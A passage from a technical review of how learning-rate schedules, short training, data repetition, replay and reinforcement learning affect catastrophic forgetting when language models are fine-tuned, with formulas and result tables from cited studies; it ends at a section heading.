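In gradient flow, the shape of the schedule makes no difference because the result depends only on the sum of the learning rates. Real training differs from gradient flow in at least two ways, which have opposite effects.

One is noise. Every batch gives a slightly different gradient, so at a constant rate the weights keep jittering around a good solution, and this can hurt old and new abilities alike. Lowering the rate lets them settle. The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to continued pretraining includes this effect. In addition to the damage $\Delta L$, which depends only on the sum of learning rates, it has a term for decay. If pretraining ended at a rate of zero, that term works out as an addition to the loss of

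$$C\sum_{k=1}^{T}\eta_k\,\lambda^{T-k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.999$$

where $C$ is a fitted constant. The last step counts in full and a step 1,000 steps earlier counts for 37%, so a schedule that ends with small steps has a lower predicted loss. But a typical fine-tuning run is too short for this to matter much. Over 375 steps, the weighted sum is about 3.1e-3 for a constant rate of 1e-5 and 2.9e-3 for cosine decay from 2e-5, a difference of 8%. The value of $\lambda$ also comes from pretraining and may not suit fine-tuning.

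The other departure is curvature. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, bound the rise in the loss on an old task's training data for plain gradient descent. For a single later task, their bound has the form

$$\text{forgetting} \le -\sum_t \eta_t\,\langle g^{\text{old}}_t, g^{\text{new}}_t\rangle + \frac{\beta L^2}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2$$

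where $g^{\text{old}}_t$ and $g^{\text{new}}_t$ are the gradients of the two tasks, $\beta$ limits the curvature and $L$ limits the length of the gradients. The first sum is helpful when the gradients agree and harmful when they conflict. The second depends on the squares of the learning rates. Among schedules with equal sums, a constant rate has the smallest sum of squares, and cosine decay to zero has one 1.5 times as large. By this bound, cosine decay could do more damage than a constant rate. An upper bound does not prove that it does.

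### A fair test

Testing cosine decay requires two comparisons, here for the example run of 375 steps:

| Comparison | Cosine peak | Constant rate | Sums of learning rates | What a difference would reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal peak | 1e-5 | 1e-5 | 1.9e-3 and 3.75e-3 | Shape and amount of training together |
| Equal sum | 2e-5 | 1e-5 | 3.75e-3 in both | Shape, including the higher peak it requires |

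Comparing schedules at the same peak learning rate shows what happens when someone changes only the schedule in a configuration file. Comparing them at the same summed learning rate removes the difference in the amount of training. Both comparisons need scores on the target task as well as on general abilities, preferably at several peak rates.

Most studies of forgetting include neither comparison, because they give every run the same schedule. This is good practice when the question is about something else, but such a study cannot show that its schedule helps. For example, *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one schedule for all the replay methods it compared, so that differences would come from the replay.

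A learning-rate schedule is not enough to prevent forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues used warmup, cosine decay and a single epoch in the run that lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's general ability by 46 points. Lin and colleagues used cosine decay in the MedCalc runs with severe forgetting. The small models that Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on code also forgot substantially, although every run used cosine decay and lasted at most one epoch.

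Loose terminology can also make the evidence for decay look stronger than it is. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetune Once*, say that "annealing" reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting. In their equations, however, they compare two linear decays that differ only in the starting rate, so their argument supports small steps rather than decay. They set the lower starting rate to 1e-7, although another part of their method can make the steps up to ten times larger.

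### Direct comparisons of constant and decaying rates

O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules in fine-tuning at equal peaks. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000 examples, using two customer datasets, three batch sizes and four learning rates. The differences below are in average loss on held-out examples of the target task:

| Peak learning rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1e-4 | Constant better in all six pairs, by 0.0175 on average |
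| 3e-4 | Nearly tied (constant better by 0.0019 on average) |
| 1e-3 | Cosine better in all six pairs, by 0.0448 on average |
| 3e-3 | Cosine better by 2.03 on average at the end of training |

A constant rate probably does better at 1e-4 because the model is undertrained there and benefits from a learning rate that, summed over all steps, is twice as large as with cosine decay. At 3e-3 the constant runs became unstable and ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 above their lowest. Cosine decay thus makes a high learning rate safer for the target task. This is a weaker reason to use it for someone who has already chosen a low rate to limit forgetting, and the schedule comparison did not measure forgetting.

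Zheng, Sun and colleagues measured forgetting in small image classifiers. They divided 100 image classes into ten tasks and trained a network on them one after another. The network generally forgot more with a constant learning rate than with one that decayed within each task. When the decay continued across tasks without restarting, forgetting stayed close to zero, but average accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules.

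The comparison uses equal starting rates but very unequal amounts of training. The formula for the restarting decay schedule divides the starting rate by the step number. With a starting rate of 0.1 and 3,550 steps per task, the learning rates sum to 355 for the constant schedule and about 0.9 for the decaying one. If the experiments followed the formula, the decaying schedule involved about 1/400 as much training, which would have given the network little opportunity to forget old tasks.

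### Raising the rate again in continued pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pretraining. Anyone who continues training must then either keep that rate or raise it and let it decay again. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues tested both options on models with 405 million parameters that had been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. They then trained the models on either 300 billion tokens of newer English text or 200 billion tokens of German.

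The experiments compared constant learning rates of 3e-5 and 3e-4 with cosine decay from peaks of 1.5e-4, 3e-4 and 6e-4 to a tenth of each peak. The lower constant rate caused the least forgetting in both languages, but the model also learned the least German at that rate. All the cosine runs learned the new data better than either constant run, and higher peaks increased both learning and forgetting.

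Two of the runs by Ibrahim and colleagues had nearly the same learning rate summed over training. One used cosine decay from 6e-4 to 6e-5, which averages about 3.3e-4, only 10% above the other's constant rate of 3e-4. The cosine run learned the new data better, which is evidence that decay helps learning in long runs. They do not discuss which run forgot more.

Cosine decay did not prevent forgetting. With a peak learning rate of 3e-4, the loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 after training on the English data and to 3.56 after the German. Replacing 1% of the German data with old text lowered the 3.56 to 2.83, while the loss on German rose only from 1.11 to 1.12. None of the tested changes to the schedule reduced forgetting this much with so small an increase in loss on the new data.

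The same experiments suggest that the length of the warmup matters little. After 50 billion tokens, losses on both old and new text were similar whether the warmup took up 0%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the run. Tissue and Wang's explanation is that changing the warmup in a long run barely alters the sum of learning rates or the decay term.

This may not hold for short fine-tuning runs. The models with shorter warmups forgot faster at first, and the one with no warmup had a temporary spike in loss. Training lasted 50 billion tokens, or about 22,000 steps, which was long enough for these differences to fade. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps could end before they fade.

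Ibrahim and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate again can itself cause forgetting. They propose "infinite" schedules, which hold the rate constant across datasets and decay it only to produce a finished model. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports that such schedules consistently beat repeated cosine decay on large vision and language datasets, with less forgetting.

That result counts against cosine decay for a model that will go through several rounds of training. It matters less for a single round of fine-tuning, because most released models have already finished their decay, so the rate has to rise from near zero anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers also release a version from before the decay, since it adapts better to new domains. Such a version might also forget less, if Rofin and colleagues are right that decay in pretraining makes a model more fragile.

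### FINCH: a schedule that follows the loss

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues propose FINCH, a schedule that does nearly the opposite of cosine decay. It takes small steps while the loss on the new data is high and larger steps as the loss falls.

Their argument begins with one step of plain gradient descent, which changes the weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Suppose that the log-probability of any old answer has a gradient no longer than $G$ and a curvature no greater than $H$. A Taylor expansion then limits the change in that log-probability:

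$$\left|\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right| \le \eta\,G\,\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 H\,\|g\|^2$$

The next step is to limit $\|g\|$ by the loss. For one token, let $p$ be the model's probabilities and $q$ the target probabilities. The gradient is the prediction error $p - q$ multiplied by a matrix that describes how the weights affect the model's outputs. If that matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor $M$, then

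$$\|g\| \le M\,\|p-q\|_1 \le M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)} \le M\sqrt{2\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the token. The middle inequality is Pinsker's, which limits the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence. The last holds because the KL divergence is never larger than the cross-entropy loss. Since the square root is concave, the same limit applies to the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over a batch. Putting it into the expansion gives

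$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \le \sqrt{2}\,GM\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + HM^2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}$$

For small steps the first term dominates, so the forgetting in one step is at most of the order of the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss. At a constant learning rate, this limit is highest early in training. Setting $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$ keeps it level throughout. The rule that Prashant and colleagues use is

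$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_i + \varepsilon}},\ 5\times10^{-5}\right), \qquad \bar{\mathcal{L}}_i = 0.9\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\eta_{\text{base}}$ at 1e-5, the learning rate is 5e-6 at a smoothed loss of 4, 1e-5 at a loss of 1, and 5e-5 at a loss of 0.04, where it reaches the cap. The smoothing makes the rate follow the trend more than single batches. If the loss has been steady at 1 and one batch has a loss of 4, the rate falls by only 12%.

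Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B on three tasks that the models did badly: facts about 200 invented authors, university-level chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. Ordinary SFT ran for up to five epochs with a 5% warmup and cosine decay. The general score averages the changes on MMLU, IFEval and two tests of common sense. For Galician, the target score is how often a judge model picked the tuned model's Galician over the original's, adjusted for ties.

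| Model and task | Target, SFT | Target, FINCH | General change, SFT | General change, FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new facts | 83.5 | 83.3 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 62.5 | 65.0 | −10.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen, Galician | 89.0 | 90.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Llama, new facts | 83.3 | 84.3 | −9.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama, chemistry | 55.8 | 56.7 | −9.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama, Galician | 97.0 | 98.5 | −8.5 | −0.5 |

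In total, scores fell by 61.9 points with SFT and 3.9 with FINCH, or 93% less. FINCH's total includes two small rises. Without them, its drop is 5.7 points, still 91% less than SFT's. FINCH also matched or nearly matched the target score in every case, whereas ordinary SFT at a small learning rate preserved general abilities but learned less.

Some of the forgetting was a change in how the models answer. After Qwen learned the new facts through SFT, its average answer on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, which makes it harder to satisfy detailed instructions. On TruthfulQA, the same model lost 13.9 points with SFT and 2.6 with FINCH. FINCH only partly protected the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy), with calibration error rising by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 for SFT.

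The IFEval score for Llama in Galician seems to rest on very little data. The changes for all ten methods are close to multiples of 4.2 points, as they would be with a sample of 24 prompts. SFT's drop of 16.7 points would then amount to four prompts. The overall pattern does not depend on this score, since SFT forgot far more in all six settings.

### What makes FINCH work

The results are much stronger than the theory behind them. The bound is not tight, and Prashant and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For a token with probability 0.99, the prediction error is 0.02, but the bound allows 0.14. The bound also assumes that every update points in the direction most harmful to old abilities. Over a whole run, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so smaller steps do not lower it if the model needs proportionally more of them.

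A larger gap is that the proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. In the proof, a high loss is dangerous because it allows a large gradient and therefore a large step. AdamW divides out the scale of the gradient, so a high loss does not increase the step size in the same way. FINCH may well work because it takes small steps early in training, but the proof does not explain why that should help with AdamW.

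The same feature of Adam explains an additional check. Prashant and colleagues tested whether gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length, could replace FINCH. They fine-tuned both models on the new facts with five different limits:

| Maximum gradient length | Qwen, target | Qwen, general change | Llama, target | Llama, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
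| 0.1 | 82.3 | −8.4 | 83.0 | −10.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.8 | −8.3 | 82.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.001 | 71.8 | −7.1 | 78.0 | −3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 58.5 | −4.6 | 62.8 | −0.4 |

Clipping gradients to 0.1 or 0.01 changed little, and stronger clipping reduced forgetting mainly by reducing learning. This is roughly what one would expect with Adam, which scales the gradients back up if clipping shortens them all to the same length. The steps start to shrink only when gradients are clipped to about 0.001, because the typical gradient of a single weight, with the total spread over 4 billion weights, is then as small as the constant in Adam's denominator (1e-8 by default). Clipping is therefore a poor substitute for FINCH, but the check hardly tests whether other ways of taking smaller early steps would work as well.

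The main comparison, between FINCH and SFT, has a similar limitation because the two differed in schedule shape and could also differ in the peak and sum of their learning rates. Prashant and colleagues chose the SFT settings for performance on the target task, without regard to forgetting. They included no run with a constant learning rate, and none in which the rate rose along FINCH's curve without following the loss. A long warmup with no decay might achieve much of the same benefit.

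All of this evidence comes from the method's inventors and from models with at most 8 billion weights. Even so, it casts serious doubt on the advice to use cosine decay to reduce forgetting, because in all six settings a schedule that ends near its highest learning rate preserved far more general ability than one that ends near zero.

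## When short training or a small learning rate fails to teach the task

In Lin and colleagues' experiments on medical calculations, lowering the learning rate from 5e-6 to 1e-6 preserved 31 points of general ability and lowered the target-task score by only 2.4 points. A low rate reduces learning much more on some other tasks. When models were trained on invented facts, it eliminated about half of the gain. When a model was trained on long mathematical reasoning, one epoch at a low rate damaged instruction following more than one epoch at five times the rate.

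How much short training or a small learning rate hurts learning of the task seems to depend mainly on how much of the task the model can already do and how many training examples teach the same thing.

### What every example teaches and what only one example teaches

A fine-tuning set teaches some things in every example, such as answering with a single letter, and other things in only one, such as where an author was born. Suppose that all $N$ examples need the same weight $w$, and that example $i$ also needs a weight $v_i$ of its own. If all weights start at 0 and should end at 1, the average loss is

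$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}(v_i-1)^2$$

In gradient flow, where $t$ is the sum of the learning rates, this gives

$$w = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad v_i = 1 - e^{-t/N}$$

The shared weight reaches 0.9 at $t = 2.3$. With 3,600 examples, each individual weight is only at 0.0006 by then and doesn't reach 0.9 until about $t = 8{,}300$. The gap is smaller in a real model, because related facts share weights and Adam enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are usually close to zero. But a short run at a low learning rate will still learn the answer format long before it learns the facts.

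A model learns even faster if it already has the skill and only has to learn to use it by default. That would explain why ten examples were enough to restore refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tested the role of existing skills with an artificial counting task. Models learned the task at a small learning rate if pretraining had given them a strongly relevant ability. Models with a weak relevant ability did not learn it at that rate, and took longer at a medium one.

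However, when the training data contained a misleading shortcut, the models learned it quickly even at the small learning rate. A falling training loss at a small learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning the intended task.

### New facts and a little-known language

The clearest measurements of lost task learning come from *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, in which Prashant and colleagues compared their FINCH schedule with ordinary SFT at two learning rates. Their test of new facts used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have known the facts beforehand. The models trained on 90% of these and then had to choose the right answers to 400 reworded questions.

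At the small learning rate, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 1.5 points on general tests instead of 9.6, but it reached only 65.8% on the new facts instead of 83.5%. Llama-3-8B lost 1.4 points instead of 9.0 and reached 69.5% instead of 83.3%.

The table includes their other two tasks. "Gain kept" is the share of ordinary SFT's improvement that the model still achieved. The last column shows results for a different method, which excludes from the loss every token that is too hard for the model.

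| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary rate | Small rate | Gain kept at small rate | Gain kept without hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new facts | 53.5 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 41% | 1% |
| Llama, new facts | 52.8 | 83.3 | 69.5 | 55% | −7% |
| Qwen, chemistry | 29.2 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 83% | 60% |
| Llama, chemistry | 38.3 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 77% | 95% |
| Qwen, Galician | 50.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 71% | 81% |
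| Llama, Galician | 50.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 94% | 96% |

The small learning rate hurt the learning of new facts most. The models also could not learn new facts without training on the hard tokens, as expected if those tokens are the names, places and dates that the models have to memorise. On the other two tasks, most of the improvement came from tokens that were already fairly easy for the models to predict.

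The chemistry differences are uncertain because the test may have been small. All the scores are multiples of 1/120, and if the test had 120 questions, Qwen got seven fewer right with the small learning rate and Llama got five fewer. The Galician scores may understate how hard it is to learn a language. The judge model compared only the quality of the Galician, not whether the answers were correct or helpful, and its first criterion was whether a response was in Galician. Every training example teaches a model to answer in Galician, so a model could improve a lot just by no longer drifting into Spanish or Portuguese.

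Prashant and colleagues chose the small learning rate to keep forgetting low, so the low forgetting at that rate is not a finding. For each model and task, they tried six rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and took the largest that kept average forgetting under 2 points on validation tests. They do not report which rates they chose.

They also trained for at most five epochs, or 1,125 steps with 3,600 training questions and a batch size of 16. Lin and colleagues' medical runs lasted about 12,600 steps. This difference may partly explain why the two groups disagree about whether a small learning rate is good enough. Halving the rate requires about twice as many steps, so 20 epochs at the small rate might have taught the models many more of the facts, though nobody knows how much the models would then have forgotten.

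Learning new facts does not require losing this much general ability, since FINCH taught them as well as the ordinary learning rate did, with little forgetting.

### Long reasoning gets worse before it gets better

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a case in which a smaller learning rate, usually advised to limit forgetting, caused more of it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model. The solutions included a long passage of thinking and could run to 16,384 tokens. One epoch at 1e-5 lowered the model's IFEval score from 64.2% to 40.5%, while one epoch at 5e-5 lowered it only to 54.3%. The model also learned more mathematics at the higher rate.

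They then trained for eight epochs at a learning rate of 5e-5, with a 10% warmup and cosine decay, and tested the model along the way. Instruction following collapsed within the first 20 steps, recovered, and ended above its starting point. The table orders these tests and the short runs by the sum of the learning rates up to that point, on the assumption that each short run was separate and its learning rate decayed to zero. MATH-500 is a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems. The scores for the long run are averages over three repetitions.

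| Training | Steps | Sum of learning rates | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 64.2 |
| Long run | 10 | 3.9e-5 | 79.3 | 59.4 |
| Long run | 20 | 1.6e-4 | 68.2 | 35.6 |
| One epoch at 1e-5 | 80 | 4.0e-4 | 82.2 | 40.5 |
| Long run | 40 | 6.3e-4 | 88.1 | 45.4 |
| Two epochs at 1e-5 | 160 | 8.0e-4 | 88.9 | 41.6 |
| One epoch at 5e-5 | 80 | 2.0e-3 | 90.5 | 54.3 |
| Long run | 80 | 2.4e-3 | 90.6 | 58.2 |
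| Long run | 320 | 1.25e-2 | 94.9 | 65.9 |
| Long run | 640 | 1.6e-2 | 95.3 | 68.4 |

From step 20 of the long run onwards, the mathematics scores rise with the learning rate summed over training steps, whatever the peak rate was. The IFEval scores do too, except after two epochs at 1e-5. So the low rate probably did harm only by leaving the model near the bottom of a dip in scores that the higher rate had already carried it through. About five epochs at 1e-5 would give the same sum as one epoch at 5e-5, but Ren and colleagues report no such run.

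The score may dip because the model's answers become too long. On IFEval, the average answer grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at step 20, then shrank to 3,800 by the end. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so most answers at step 20 probably never finished. The model seems to have learned to start a long passage of thinking before it learned to end one, which would make its score collapse even if it could still follow instructions.

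More training does not always restore lost performance. Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 55.2% to 26.5% on IFEval and recovered only to 42.3% after eight epochs, although its mathematics score rose by 18 points. InternLM2.5-20B-Base also ended below its starting score. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test.

The data also mattered. After Qwen3-14B-Base trained for eight epochs on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, it scored 52.8% on IFEval, its score on a programming test fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and its mathematics got slightly worse. Too much training can also harm a model. Sixteen epochs at a constant learning rate of 1e-4 eventually lowered most scores, including mathematics.

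It is doubtful whether an aligned model would recover in the same way. These were all base models, which Ren and colleagues chose so they could study what a model newly learns instead of what it retains. A base model's IFEval score can rise simply because the fine-tuning data teach it to answer requests. An aligned model has already learned that, so it has more to lose. Ren and colleagues cite *Through the Valley* (2025), which found a dip and recovery in instruction-tuned models, but only in mathematics, the subject those models were trained on. In Ren and colleagues' own experiments, the long reasoning also weakened refusals of harmful requests, even as other abilities improved.

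### Repeating a small dataset

If a task needs many training steps and there are few examples, the examples have to be repeated. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over about 2,500 of their problems with one pass over all 20,480, using 640 steps of 32 examples in both cases. On the target task, the model trained on repeated data solved 61.7% of a set of competition problems, against 48.0% for the single-pass model. It also scored higher on IFEval (63.4% against 59.8%), although it was slightly worse at recognising made-up information.

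This agrees with Kopiczko and colleagues, who found that 128 passes over 400 worked solutions beat one pass over 51,200 without extra forgetting. But they measured forgetting only with MMLU, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model did not have to write anything. MMLU scores barely reflected the forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' bar-exam run. The result from Kopiczko and colleagues is therefore good evidence about factual knowledge but little evidence about writing, following instructions or refusing.

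What the repetition taught was largely how to finish. They broke down the answers of Olmo3-7B to a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training | Answers that finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over 51,200 examples | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 passes over 12,800 examples | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 passes over 3,200 examples | 99% | 40% | 41% |

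Accuracy among finished answers barely changed. The model's reasoning may still have changed, since a model that rarely finishes may finish mainly on the easier questions. But another experiment also suggests that the form of the solutions mattered more than their content. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and better on the science questions.

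It is unclear why repetition helps a model learn to stop. Each of the three runs in the table contained 51,200 endings, so the number of endings cannot be the reason. Kopiczko and colleagues present the advantage of repetition as an open problem.

They suggest adding epochs until the model predicts nearly every token of its training examples correctly. Olmo3-7B got 76% of them right after one pass and 98% after sixteen, and its scores then levelled off. Further passes can lower scores. Qwen3-4B averaged 29% on the target tests after eight passes but only 12% after 128. The number of training steps was fixed, however, so the lower score also reflects a much smaller set of examples. The rule ignores forgetting, and an aligned model may have forgotten a good deal by the time it has memorised a narrow dataset.

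In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang could repeat 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions up to 64 times before the loss on held-out target text began to rise. That is less training than it sounds, because each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so each pass over the data was a single step. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples with a batch size of 16 takes more than 64 steps in the first fifth of an epoch. The models were also small, with only 150 million weights, and had been pre-trained on only about 4 billion tokens.

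So the figure does not conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on customer data stopped helping after about two epochs. That two-epoch limit concerns overfitting, not forgetting.

### Replay alongside longer training

Replay, which mixes general data into the fine-tuning set, is another way to train for longer. It is usually used to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve the target task. Without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little or none of the target data, which is also when a small learning rate is least likely to be enough.

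They give two possible reasons. Replay makes the change in data less abrupt, and that change causes the loss to jump during the first steps of fine-tuning. Replay may also keep the model from overfitting a small dataset.

The benefit carried over to larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to operate websites from recorded demonstrations, mixing in ordinary instruction data improved its accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a starting point of 32.9%. When the base version was trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying general web text improved its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. The original training data were unavailable for both models, so Kotha and Liang used public data similar to that from the previous stage of training.

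Replay increases computing time. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples are replay, the run needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps to cover the same target data. For example, a run with 25% replay needs a third more steps, and one with 50% replay needs twice as many.

In the small models, replay also clearly reduced the rise in loss on general text. Kotha and Liang did not measure forgetting in the Llama models, but Zheng and colleagues succeeded by mixing in old data, which suggests that replay can preserve a great deal. For someone whose task needs many passes, adding replay looks more promising than lowering the learning rate until the model stops learning. None of these experiments compared the two methods at equal scores on the target task.

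A developer who controls pretraining can also mix the fine-tuning data into it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a team at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, did this with the data as a small share of the pretraining text, repeated 10 to 50 times. After fine-tuning, these models did better on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs than models with ordinary pretraining, and they had forgotten less. The results fit the idea that a model needs gentler fine-tuning for a subject it already knows.

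### Telling in advance which kind of task it is

Partial learning is of little use for new facts or long reasoning. A model that has half-learned a birthplace still gives the wrong one, and a model that has half-learned to reason at length never reaches an answer. With a new answer format, by contrast, the first few training steps bring most of the benefit.

A quick first test is to put a few training examples in the original model's prompt and see whether it gets better at new ones. If it does, the model probably already has the skill and fine-tuning only has to make it the default, so a small learning rate is a reasonable start. But if the task is to learn facts about invented authors, examples about one author cannot help the model answer questions about another.

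The original model's probabilities for the example answers also help predict whether a short run or a small learning rate will be enough. Which tokens have low probability matters more than the average. The model will quickly learn opening words or labels that recur in every example, but it will need more passes or larger steps to learn names, numbers or unfamiliar words that each occur in only a few examples.

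A short trial run can roughly measure how fast a model learns each domain. *DomainPilot* (2026) fits a curve to the loss in each domain of a training mixture and estimates an exponent $\alpha$ for how fast the loss falls. Chat had the highest exponent, at 0.548, followed by mathematics at 0.112, programming at 0.098 and tool use at 0.085. If these are exponents of an ordinary power law, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is 3.5 times as much for chat and about 3,500 times for tool use. Extrapolating that far from a short run is unreliable, but the difference between chat and the other domains is large enough to be useful. *DomainPilot* uses the exponents to decide how much data each domain should get, and does not test whether they predict which tasks can be learned with a small learning rate.

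For tasks with long answers, the trial should also record how many answers finish before the length limit. If many are cut off, low scores on other abilities may be temporary, and comparing learning rates at that point could favour the wrong one.

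## Choosing settings for both gain and retention, and the comparison with on-policy training

People fine-tuning a model usually try several learning rates and batch sizes and keep the version that scores best on the target task, without considering its general abilities. In 2025 and 2026, researchers came to disagree about whether this practice explains much of the severe forgetting reported for SFT.

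Researchers disagree about whether forgetting comes from off-policy data or from the training settings. Those who blame the data hold that training on the model's own answers avoids most of the forgetting. If they are right, a small learning rate can only reduce forgetting that is inherent to SFT.

### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. The SFT training set contained only correct answers, written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the better answers in the group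 more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Forgetting here means the average drop in score across the two other tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety tests. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means the score rose.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
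| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it changed little except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO but in most cases forgot just as little. Chen and colleagues concluded that the on-policy data was the reason for the reduced forgetting.

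They also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers. When the original model wrote all the answers before training began, the model still forgot a lot. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and did about as well as ordinary SFT on the target task, or better.

### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a reason in *RL's Razor*. Many tasks have more than one good solution, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the model's old behaviour because it only reweights answers that the model already gives. SFT pulls the model towards whichever solution the training examples happen to use.

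They measure nearness with the KL divergence. For a tuned model with answer probabilities $q$ and an original model with probabilities $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the original model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Removing C and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.857 and B 0.143. This distribution has a divergence of 0.36 from the original, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If every training example has answer B, SFT pushes the model towards always answering B, which has a divergence of 2.30. If every example had answer A instead, the divergence would be 0.51.

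Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect solution. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the proof gives reason to expect a tendency in that direction but does not guarantee the result.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to tell even digits from odd ones and to classify pictures of clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The divergence from the original model on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In language models the divergence accounted for 71%. (These figures use the divergence in the opposite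 direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which predicted forgetting slightly better.)

In the digit task, off-policy examples caused little forgetting when they were close to what the model would have produced, which suggests that off-policy data is not harmful in itself. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and a network trained on it with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

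Chen and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between divergence and forgetting in their own models, 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. When Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers produced about three times as much divergence as SFT on its own answers (9.2 against 3.0), but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0).

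Their own explanation uses a simulation with two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for the new task. An objective like that of SFT took probability away from the old curve to cover the new one, while an objective like that of reinforcement learning mostly moved the second curve into place. However, the SFT-like run that learned the new task used a learning rate of 0.15, while the run with the other objective used 0.01. An SFT-like run at 0.01 did not learn the task within 1,000 steps. Without a longer run at the low rate, the simulation does not show how much of the difference comes from the objective and how much from the learning rate.

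### Self-distillation

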